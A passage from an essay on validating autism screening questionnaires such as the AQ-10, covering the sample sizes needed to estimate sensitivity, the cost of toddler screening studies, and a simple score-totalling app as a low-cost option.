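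But some claims are easier to support. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of item scores in less than a second. Even comparing a tool's results with diagnoses doesn't require a 14-site trial. Ashwood and colleagues tested the AQ-10 on 425 adults using one clinic's records. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 140 autistic people, which is how many the Maudsley clinic diagnosed in about two years. A developer could ask a similar clinic to collect answers before each assessment and compare them with the diagnoses afterwards.

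Testing a tool meant to screen every toddler costs much more. If 1 in 31 toddlers is autistic, a study must follow about 4,300 to find 140 who are. Researchers can reduce the cost by fully assessing only a sample of those who screen negative, but if they assess none of them, they can't tell how many autistic children the tool missed.

A developer who cannot afford to produce any of this evidence can still offer a free app that adds up the answers on the published form, shows the cut-off and explains that the score is not a diagnosis. Families would lose very little, because a classifier trained on the same scores gives no information beyond that total.
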